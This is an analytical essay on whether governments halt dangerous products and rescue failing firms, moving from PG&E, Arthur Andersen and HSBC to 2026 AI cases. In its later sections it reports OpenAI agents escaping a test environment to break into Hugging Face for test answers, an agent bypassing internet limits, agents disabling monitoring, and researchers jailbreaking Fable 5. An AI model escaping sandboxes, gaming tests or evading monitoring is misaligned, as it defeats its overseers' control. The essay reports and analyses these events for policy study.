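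Moving slowly may have been reasonable if PG&E was improving. But a takeover was also unattractive, even though Golden State Energy had made it possible, because state officials would have become responsible for the next fire and California would have had to pay the shareholders for the business.

PG&E did stop the most dangerous part of its service at times, by cutting power to some lines when strong, dry winds were forecast. In October 2019 it left more than two million people without electricity, some of them for days. The shutoffs probably prevented fires, but they were hard on people who needed medical equipment or refrigerated medicine. Officials could tolerate the interruption because it was local and everyone knew it would end.

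### Arthur Andersen and HSBC

Prosecutors who hesitate to charge a large firm often have Arthur Andersen in mind. It was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and audited the energy company Enron. As the Securities and Exchange Commission began to investigate Enron in late 2001, Andersen's staff destroyed large numbers of documents. Prosecutors charged the firm with obstruction in March 2002, and a jury convicted it in June. Convicted felons cannot audit public companies, so Andersen gave up that work by the end of August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but by then almost nothing remained of the firm, which had employed about 28,000 people in the United States.

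The indictment was not the only cause of Andersen's closure, since major clients had begun to leave before it. Clients pay an auditor mainly for its reputation, so Andersen could not withdraw one bad product and keep selling the rest. Most of its clients found new auditors within months, often by following their old audit team to one of the four remaining large firms. Losing one of those four would have been much more disruptive. When one of them, KPMG, admitted in 2005 to helping wealthy clients evade taxes, prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charge if it reformed.

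HSBC, a British bank, was a far larger target. Prosecutors found that drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through its American bank, and that HSBC had hidden about $660 million of payments for customers in Iran, Cuba and other countries under sanctions. The most detailed account of what followed is *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee that the committee never adopted. It relies on internal Treasury e-mails because the Justice Department would not hand over its records.

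According to the e-mails, the department's money laundering section recommended in September 2012 that HSBC plead guilty. On 10 September George Osborne, the British finance minister, wrote to the Federal Reserve and the Treasury that prosecuting HSBC could cause contagion. The next day the American bank regulator said that a guilty plea would require it to consider a hearing on revoking HSBC's American charter. British regulators said that even the threat of revocation "could result in a global financial disaster". In November Attorney General Eric Holder offered HSBC a deal without a guilty plea, and in December the bank agreed to pay about $1.92 billion. Prosecutors dropped the charges five years later.

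The decision rested on very little analysis. The Justice Department had asked the Treasury how a prosecution would affect the financial system, and the Treasury replied that it could not meaningfully assess this. The most specific warnings came from HSBC's home government, which had an interest in protecting the bank. Those warnings may still have been right, since a global bank that could no longer process dollar payments might well have faced a run.

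In March 2013 Holder told the Senate that some institutions had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them". American Banker's *Transcript* shows that he said twice that he was not talking about HSBC. The House staff left out both remarks when they quoted him, and treated the quotation as an admission about HSBC. In May he told the House that "Banks are not too big to jail". The e-mails still suggest that fear of contagion influenced the decision on HSBC, though they record what Treasury officials heard, not what Holder was thinking.

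Fear of contagion is also a poor reason for not charging HSBC's executives, since the bank could have replaced them. Holder told the senators that prosecuting responsible individuals deters crime more than prosecuting a company does. Prosecutors charged nobody at HSBC in this case, though they may have lacked the evidence against any one person.

Later cases suggest that officials could have convicted HSBC without closing it. The main danger was that the bank might lose its charter, and regulators could have decided before the plea whether to revoke it, as they did with Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas in 2014. Both banks pleaded guilty and stayed open. New York's regulator also barred BNP Paribas from processing some dollar payments for a year, which punished the business lines involved without threatening the whole bank. In 2013, the legal scholar Gabriel Markoff studied public companies convicted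 between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. Prosecutors may have avoided charging the firms most likely to collapse, so his finding does not show that every firm would survive a conviction.

### Stopping the product and keeping the firm

| Firm | What stopped | For how long | Substitute | What became of the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | 737 MAX flights | 20 months in the United States | Older planes and fewer flights | Survived under the same owners |
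| Takata | Use of old inflators, car by car | For good, but over many years | New inflators, some made by Takata | Sold, except for the inflator lines |
| PG&E | Power on some lines in dangerous winds | Hours or days at a time | None for most customers | Left bankruptcy with its customers and licence |
| Arthur Andersen | Audits of public companies | For good | Four other large firms | Collapsed |
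| HSBC | No major service | Not applicable | Other banks, but not quickly | Paid $1.92 billion and reformed its controls |

Officials stopped a dangerous product completely only when customers had something else to use. When substitutes were scarce, as with Takata's inflators, they withdrew the product gradually, starting with the most dangerous units. PG&E's customers had no substitute, so the company interrupted service briefly in the places most at risk. Officials kept a firm open if people needed it for other work or to repair the damage it had done.

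Andersen is the clearest exception, because the firm did not survive the loss of its main service. HSBC is a different kind of exception, because officials left its services alone even though its customers could eventually have used other banks. These cases are also famous ones involving large firms. Contaminated injections from the New England Compounding Center, a small American pharmacy, began killing people in 2012 and eventually killed more than 60. The pharmacy gave up its licence within weeks and went bankrupt. Few people had a reason to defend it, because other suppliers could easily replace it.

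Withdrawing a product also does little to change the habits that produced it. The 737 MAX came back with safer software, but three years later the panel blew out of the Alaska Airlines plane because Boeing's workers had failed to replace four bolts. Regulators could test whether Boeing had repaired MCAS, but it was much harder to test whether the company had changed enough to avoid other mistakes, and they let the plane return without settling that.

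## Would a government rescue an AI company that ran out of money?

Boeing could turn to private investors when the pandemic hit, but an AI company that investors had given up on would not have that option. No government has yet had to decide whether to rescue a leading AI developer. The best evidence is therefore what officials and executives have said, how AI companies finance each other, and how the White House treated the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026.

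### The backstop dispute

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could help pay for AI infrastructure. Such a backstop is a promise to repay lenders if the borrower can't. Suppose a company borrows $50 billion for data centres, and lenders want 9% interest because they worry about default. With a federal guarantee they might accept 5%, which would save the company $2 billion a year even while it could still pay its debts. The government pays nothing unless the company defaults, but taxpayers carry the risk from the start.

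Friar soon withdrew the remark, calling it clumsily worded (Albergotti, 2025, *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*). David Sacks, the White House adviser, ruled out a bailout the next day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail" (Axios, *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*).

Critics also cite Altman's remark on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast that the government would end up as AI's "insurer of last resort". Altman later said he had meant a catastrophe, such as a huge cyberattack carried out with AI, not a company's debts. The context supports him, because he was comparing AI with nuclear power, where the government covers part of the risk of accidents. But if the government paid for damage caused by a company's models, it could also save that company from bankruptcy.

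Leicht thinks OpenAI gains more from seeming too big to fail than it would from a bailout. Investors and foreign governments are more willing to sign large deals with a company they expect to survive. Politicians are also slower to withdraw help with permits, energy and copyright if they fear causing a crash. On this view, Friar's mistake was being explicit, because that pushed the White House into saying no. But Sacks made his promise when OpenAI could still raise money easily, and it would be harder to keep in a crisis.

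### How far one failure might spread

Daleep Singh, a former deputy national security adviser, told Axios that other technology companies buy AI chips partly because they fear being left behind. He thought this fear would vanish if OpenAI stumbled, and that perhaps half of the AI investment then supporting American growth would stop. He still did not expect the government to step in.

Circular financing, in which a supplier helps fund its own customer, also ties the companies together. For example, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI company that agrees to buy $15 billion of its chips. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses its investment and any remaining orders, and the AI company's lenders lose money too.

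In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined 14 such deals made since 2023. Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns* puts the totals at $300 billion of investment in financially weaker AI companies and $650 billion of debt. In return, suppliers expected $1.4 trillion of revenue. Radio Generation's *IMF warns AI investment correction, debt and cyberattacks could destabilise markets* (2026) describes this revenue as future commitments, so most of it is still to come. Even if the AI companies spent all $950 billion on these purchases, they would need another $450 billion from customers or new investors.

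The IMF has become more worried over time. In October 2025 its chief economist said that companies were paying for the AI boom mainly with shareholders' money, so a crash need not spread to the financial system. In April 2026 the IMF still said that the effect of a slowdown on financial stability "appears modest currently". By October the largest cloud companies were issuing 10% of the world's new investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024, and hedge funds were borrowing more to buy shares. One of these funds, Situational Awareness, lost money on AI investments in July and had to sell when its lenders demanded collateral, according to Realtid's *IMF*. Officials feared the same kind of forced selling from Long-Term Capital in 1998.

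Some AI borrowing comes from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks* reports that Blackstone, Apollo and several other managers limited withdrawals from such funds in the spring of 2026. These limits make a run like the one on the Reserve Primary Fund less likely, because investors cannot all take their money out in two days. But they may also discourage people from investing more, which would make it harder for AI companies to renew their loans.

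The IMF estimates that an AI slump would do fairly mild damage. In its scenario, world output is 0.4% lower by 2028. In its stress test, banks could generally absorb a downturn that included an AI slowdown, though weak banks held 22% of global bank assets, up from 18% in the 2025 test, according to MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. The IMF also warned that heavy borrowing could make the shock worse than these estimates.

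World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so a 0.4% loss is about $480 billion. By the rescue test, a $50 billion rescue would be worth it if it had better than about a one in ten chance of preventing that loss. But the slump in the IMF's scenario begins when investors learn that AI needs less computing power, or earns less, than they had hoped. Giving one company public money would not change either fact. An AI company whose revenue will never cover its debts is insolvent, not just short of cash, so lending it more money only delays the losses.

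### Why a failed company might not need saving

Albergotti argues that technology companies are groups of talented people, and that it is useful when failure disperses them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, almost all the staff said they would follow him to Microsoft. This showed how fast an AI company's staff could find new employers, but Microsoft was expanding at the time, and in an industry-wide slump competitors might be cutting jobs too. A rush of departures would also make the failed company harder to sell as a working business.

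Leicht points out that other companies could take over a failed AI company's data centres, while a carmaker's factories are costly to convert. Much of the planned spending is on data centres that nobody has built yet, so cancelling it would hurt investors and suppliers without destroying anything already built.

Leicht also thinks the politics are unfavourable. The carmakers employed many voters in Michigan, while OpenAI employs comparatively few people, mostly in California, and AI is unpopular. Congress rescued the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971 because the military needed it, and an AI company could make a similar case. The technology journalist Shakeel Hashim, whom Albergotti quotes, wrote that a backstop "is not as insane as it sounds" if the race with China is as important as officials say. Leicht replies that a company that had run out of money would struggle to persuade anyone that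 its technology was that important.

An AI company that ran out of money might not have to interrupt its service. Suppose a company takes in $40 billion a year. It spends $25 billion running its models for customers, $45 billion on research and new data centres, and $10 billion on interest, so it loses $40 billion a year. In bankruptcy it could stop building, stop most of its research and suspend interest payments. The service would bring in $15 billion a year more than it cost to run, so the company could keep operating without public money while a court looked for a buyer. This would probably work for a year or two at most, because customers would eventually leave for newer models elsewhere. If the company had been charging less than it cost to run the models, it would have to raise prices or find outside money at once.

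An overall loss is therefore weak evidence about whether a company's service could survive bankruptcy. Common Dreams' *'Working People Will Pay a High Price'* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lost $80 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $13 billion a year earlier. Net losses can also include accounting charges that use no cash.

Officials who wanted to lend to an AI company would face legal obstacles. Since 2010, the Federal Reserve has been allowed to make emergency loans only through programs open to many borrowers, and it cannot lend to insolvent ones. The FDIC can take over large firms only if they are financial companies. A president could look for money that Congress had already approved for something else, as George W. Bush did for the carmakers.

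### The campaign to rule out a rescue

In 2026, opponents of a bailout tried to make a refusal more believable by getting politicians to commit early. The Democratic representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters drafted a seven-page resolution saying that Congress should refuse funds or "exceptional regulatory support" to companies and lenders ruined by an AI crash, and should direct help to the people the crash had harmed. According to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*, nobody had introduced the resolution by 28 October, and it would not be legally binding. Casar wanted an early vote in the next Congress to get every member on the record.

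In an October report, the Open Markets Institute and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, two groups critical of corporate power, also said that failing AI companies should never get government support to stay in business. They wanted courts to liquidate or dissolve the companies in an orderly way, with federal aid going to workers and households. The British government handled Carillion similarly, but it spent public money to keep services going during the liquidation. An absolute ban on support might rule out such spending, making it harder for a government to follow through on refusing a rescue.

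The campaign also has an electoral motive. In *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argue that Obama's presidency suffered because voters thought he had rescued bankers and left everyone else on their own. On 20 November, with share prices falling, Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) again asked Democrats to reject public money for the industry under any circumstances.

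A nonbinding resolution cannot stop members of Congress from changing their minds, as some did within days in 2008. But a recorded vote would make a reversal more embarrassing, and lenders who noticed it might charge AI companies more for risky loans. Higher borrowing costs would help even if Congress eventually approved a rescue.

### Public stakes in AI companies

OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares, and suggested that other leading AI companies do the same. The shares might go into a public fund modelled on Alaska's, which invests oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth $42.6 billion. *The Doomsday Moat*, a post on the opinion blog Notes from the Circus, calls the proposal "the architecture of a future bailout assembled in advance". It argues that the government would be reluctant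 to impose any restriction that reduced OpenAI's revenue, because doing so would also reduce the value of a public asset.

The conflict of interest is real, but its seriousness depends on how much money is at stake. If withdrawing a dangerous model cut OpenAI's value by a fifth, the fund would lose about $8.5 billion, or $25 for each American. The government already has a larger interest in the company's profits through corporate tax, which takes up to $21 of every $100. A 5% stake would entitle it to only about $4 of the rest. Unlike lost tax revenue, however, a fall in the share price is immediate and visible to everyone. British ministers faced the same problem when they sold RBS shares at a loss.

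An Alaskan-style dividend from a stake of this size would give voters little reason to defend the company. Shares worth $42.6 billion come to about $125 per American, so a fund that paid out 4% a year would send each person $5 annually. Comparable stakes in several companies, or a much higher valuation, could make the dividend large enough to matter. The government could reduce the conflict of interest by separating the fund's managers from the officials who regulate AI.

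In August 2025 the administration turned $8.9 billion of federal funding already awarded to Intel, a struggling chipmaker, into a 9.9% government stake. Officials could try something similar with an AI company, but only if they found money that Congress had already provided.

### Relief from penalties for cyberattacks

Campaigners want to rule out some kinds of help that would not involve money. On 12 November 2026 President Trump's AI task force discussed limiting companies' legal exposure after cyberattacks, but reports differ on whom this would help. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* says providers of critical infrastructure would be able to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes a request that agencies not punish companies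 whose defences AI had overwhelmed. But Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, describes a 12-month limit on liability meant to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents.

If the relief is for victims, such as a bank that an AI agent has broken into, it is not a covert rescue of the AI company. If AI companies benefit too, the relief spares them a cost, but it is still not a bailout by Block's definition, which requires an aim of keeping a troubled business from failing. The three accounts describe only options under discussion or requests to agencies, not a change in the law. Only a month earlier its head, Jay Clayton, had said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). *Senate Panel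 Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) reports that senators from both parties were also pushing to make developers liable.

### The reinstatement of Nvidia's chief executive

Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips and invests in many of the companies that buy them.

| November 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 12 | Huang resigns. The finance chief, Colette Kress, takes over temporarily. |
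| Tuesday 17 | The chairman, Harvey Jones, says the board does not intend to take Huang back. |
| Friday 20 | American shares finish one of their worst weeks since 2008. |
| Weekend of 21–22 | Vice President Vance presses board members to reinstate Huang, and Trump publicly urges them to. |
| Monday 23 | The board votes unanimously to reinstate Huang. |

Nvidia's shares rose 31.48% that Monday, adding nearly $1 trillion to the company's value, according to Khaama Press' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention*. They closed at $165.05, so they must have ended the previous week at about $125.50, almost 48% below their October peak of $239.24. Monday's gain reversed about a third of that fall. The S&P 500 rose 4.7% the same day.

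Nvidia's board acknowledged "input from senior levels of the United States government", according to Associated Press' *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026). Trump said, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do", and that the market's fall had "probably" affected his thinking, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026). He is also close to Huang and owns Nvidia shares, so he may have had motives other than fear of a crash.

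This was not a rescue as defined here, because Nvidia was not failing and received no public money or guarantee. Kress was already running the company, so its customers did not need Huang back to get their chips. The White House protected Huang's job and, through it, the share price. In the rescues of Continental, GM and Chrysler, by contrast, officials or new owners kept the business going but replaced the people in charge.

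The intervention suggests that a bad week in the stock market might lead the government to break a promise not to help AI companies. But it is weaker evidence that the government would bail one out, since calls to directors cost the Treasury nothing and need no vote in Congress. It is also unclear whether investors were celebrating because they thought Huang was worth $1 trillion to Nvidia or because they concluded that the government would protect the company from now on.

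Nvidia's board kept one committee looking into reports that foreign intelligence had targeted Huang, and set up another to oversee export controls and security risks. The Justice Department was still investigating Megaspeed, and the Commerce Department restricted American sales to it on the day Huang returned. California's attorney general was investigating Nvidia, and three House committees were due to question Huang on 3 December. Trump said the US attorney general had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. But these inquiries were unfinished when the administration assured Nvidia that his return raised no national security concerns.

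## What happened when AI models were withdrawn in 2026

The US administration issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off its newest AI models three days after launch. The Pentagon was removing Anthropic's models from its own systems at the time, and later that summer OpenAI paused some of its work after its agents broke into another company's systems. Five months after the order to Anthropic, the White House pressed Nvidia to take back its chief executive following a bad week for share prices. These events are the best available evidence on whether anyone can stop AI that is already in use, though none of them involved a model that was both clearly dangerous and hard to replace.

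### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use, and separate programs called classifiers blocked requests that might help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organizations that defend computer systems.

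Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report, and on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular AI model.

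The order took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals both abroad and inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality. For example, if a bank's software sends questions to Fable 5 from 1,000 employees, 50 of whom are foreign nationals, all the questions arrive through the bank's account, so Anthropic cannot tell which ones to refuse. The bank would first have to identify its foreign staff, and every other business customer would have to do the same. Some requests come from automated agents, which makes it even harder to say whose nationality counts. Anthropic shut out all users because it could not otherwise comply immediately.

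Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, which had been available before Fable 5, but switching was not always simple. Greenberg Traurig warned companies to check whether their contracts or industry rules required a review before they sent work to a different model. It also noted that some software moves to a provider's latest model automatically, so a company might have come to rely on Fable 5 without choosing to.

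Anthropic thought the order was an overreaction. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested could also write code that exploited one of them. If so, the order removed very little danger, because anyone could get the same help from a model still on sale. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. The government published much less of its reasoning. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a possible fear that a group linked to China would reach Mythos through the flaw, but this comes from anonymous sources.

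The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Opus 4.8 answers the requests that the classifier blocks, which include more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic promised Commerce that it would look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity.

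None of this explains how Anthropic dealt with foreign nationals, the subject of the order. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* said it was unclear what changes had satisfied the Commerce Department on that point. Fable 5 went back to users around the world, so the government seems to have accepted a limit on what the model would do instead of one on who could use it.

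The shutdown was cheap because customers had not had much time to build on Fable 5. Suppose officials fear a cyberattack that would cost $10 billion. Shutting down a new model might cost its customers $50 million, which is worth it if the shutdown lowers the chance of the attack by more than 0.5 percentage points. After a year, when customers have built the model into their systems, the same shutdown might cost $5 billion and would have to lower the chance by more than 50 points. The Fable 5 shutdown is therefore good evidence that a government can stop a new model within hours, but not that it would stop an established one.

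Even so, the withdrawal lasted less than three weeks. The Next Web writes that several news outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and worries that foreign competitors would catch up. Officials did not give these reasons. If the outlets are right, pressure to bring a model back can build before many people depend on it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to Politico, as cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

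### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The American military depended on Claude much more than customers depended on Fable 5, which was new. Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, and until early 2026 it was the only one. Analysts used it to search and summarize intelligence reports. It was also one of the models in Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps the military analyze intelligence and choose targets. Manson and Eastland, in *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it’s deemed firm a supply-chain risk*, cite people familiar with the matter who said that Claude had become central to operations against Iran.

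The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally applies to firms tied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon formally notified the company on 5 March.

A memo the next day gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, the memo warned of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter". It allowed exemptions only for critical work with no viable alternative. In the meantime, the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran.

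Many of the people doing the work expected removing Claude to be slow. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a contractor's chief executive who said certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven. Some staff delayed the change because they were still using Claude to automate their work, and one agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly in hope of a settlement. Others had already stopped using it and were searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

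The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Anthropic's products. On 10 September, eight days after the deadline, its technology chief, Emil Michael, said about 90% of the work had moved to other models, as reported by Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He said Maven had moved "months ago". By early October, a spokesperson had said the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*.

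These statements come from the Pentagon, which wanted to defend its decision. Michael also gave a narrower answer in a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the tasks that Anthropic refused to allow. He may have been speaking loosely, but his answer does not exclude other uses.

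The removal went faster than the contractor expected, mainly because other companies could do the work. OpenAI agreed a deal for classified systems in the same week that the talks with Anthropic collapsed. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, much faster than either. But one official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, although the official blamed missing features such as access to e-mail, not the replacement models. Military Times reported that Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single AI supplier. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake.

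A civilian regulator would find it harder than the Pentagon did to remove a model. The Pentagon was removing a product from its own offices and contractors, so it could pay for their new software and order them to switch. An official who wanted hospitals to stop using a model would have to persuade thousands of organizations, some of which could not afford a replacement.

The case also provides little evidence of how governments treat danger, because the dispute was over who decides what the military may do with Claude. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon feared that Claude would refuse a task, or that Anthropic would change it, at a bad moment. It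 could accept that risk for six months because Claude was useful whenever it worked. A model that might attack the systems around it would pose a different risk, since each extra day of use would give it another chance to do so.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had acted under two separate laws. In August a judge in California struck down one designation as retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority ruled this way partly because Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested.

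The military's continued use of Claude after the designation did not trouble the court's majority. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticizes the court for treating that use as limited. The ruling suggests that officials can call a product, even a more dangerous model, an unacceptable risk and still phase it out gradually. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

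Anthropic could easily survive losing the Pentagon as a customer. When the Pentagon acted, the company was on course to earn nearly $20 billion a year, and its military contract was worth $200 million, about 1% of that. The company says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026).

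### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in what was supposed to be an isolated environment, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that one of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and another was more capable and unreleased.

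In its Preparedness Framework, a published safety policy, OpenAI had already promised to halt development of any model that reached a "critical" level of risk until it had specified adequate safeguards. Several experts told Nolan that the July attack seemed to meet the definition of critical. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, also saw room for dispute. The definition requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this attack may not have been serious enough. The promise is voluntary, and OpenAI decides when a model has reached the critical level and when the safeguards are adequate.

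OpenAI paused some of its work. In August it announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. On 1 September it classed a new model, GPT-6 Astra, as critical for cybersecurity, and it began releasing the model two days later. On 20 September an agent in another training run got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use of tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorized tasks in internal tests.

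These decisions probably hurt OpenAI considerably, since it was competing closely with Anthropic and others. They show that a leading company will sometimes delay its next model for safety reasons, but a delay takes nothing away from existing customers. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) quotes part of OpenAI's statement that the July incident had not affected "product functionality or service availability". The attack therefore does not seem to have interrupted any service that customers had bought, even though one of the models involved was already on the market. The September announcement was broad enough that it could have covered customers' agents too, but news reports described it as a pause in training.

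The same reports describe the pauses as OpenAI's own decisions and mention no order from a court or regulator. Officials may still have had some influence. Axios reports that in June, before the attack, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the government's request. Several inquiries followed the attack. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed in September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers.

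California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the company a "public nuisance". The suit would force OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). These demands concern how OpenAI develops models and would leave ChatGPT running. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company had found. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) described the case on 17 November.

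The fines would be small unless the court counted violations very broadly. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for the two OpenAI entities named as defendants, the fines would total $400,000. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost the company far more.

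According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. If so, an official who relied on public information would have known about roughly a third of them when deciding whether to order a stop. OpenAI's own information may also have been incomplete. The complaint cites the company's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can do that, a company that relies on monitoring to decide when to pause could pause too late.

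### Who stopped what, and for how long

| What stopped | Who decided | How deeply it was in use | What people used instead | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department restricted access, and Anthropic shut out everyone | On the market for three days | Opus 4.8 and competitors' models | 14 days for some Mythos users, almost three weeks for Fable |
| Claude at the Pentagon | Pentagon | Built into classified systems and used in a war | ChatGPT, Grok and others | Seven months to remove, and still excluded in late November |
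| OpenAI's training | OpenAI | Not yet in customers' hands | Existing models | Two weeks in August, then an open-ended pause from September |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Never released | GPT-6 Astra | Open-ended |

Anthropic shut Fable 5 off on the day the order arrived, while the Pentagon took seven months to remove other models from the same company. The Pentagon's access could also have been cut off on the first day, but it used the time to find replacements, certify them and rebuild software. In October OpenAI endorsed a legal requirement for "effective shutdown controls", but Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called technical kill switches redundant in a paper the next month, Broadband Breakfast reports. The experience of 2026 mostly supports Bogen on models that run on a company's own computers, since none of these withdrawals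 was slow because a switch was missing. The case for a kill switch is stronger for agents that can disable monitoring.

Each time a model was withdrawn, customers could switch to another, but switching removes the danger only if the substitute doesn't share it. Airlines that grounded the 737 MAX could fly older planes that didn't have its faulty software. According to Anthropic, however, the older models that replaced Fable 5 could do exactly what had alarmed the government. To remove that ability, officials would have had to withdraw many models from several companies at once, leaving customers with far fewer alternatives.

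The government also treated the two companies differently. It issued an order against Anthropic after a report that researchers had bypassed some safeguards, but no similar order is known to have followed when OpenAI's agents attacked another company. Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court, so politics could be part of the explanation. But the cases also differed in that Fable 5 was open to the public, while OpenAI's most capable model was still in testing. OpenAI also paused some of its work voluntarily, whereas Amodei had reportedly refused to withdraw Fable 5. Given these differences, even an official with no interest in politics might have seen a need for an order only in Anthropic's case.

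## Would a dangerous AI provider be kept running?

When officials and companies withdrew AI models in 2026, customers always had alternatives. A government may one day have to decide whether to let a model keep running when it is both clearly dangerous and hard to replace. There are good arguments for expecting either decision.

### Two plausible answers

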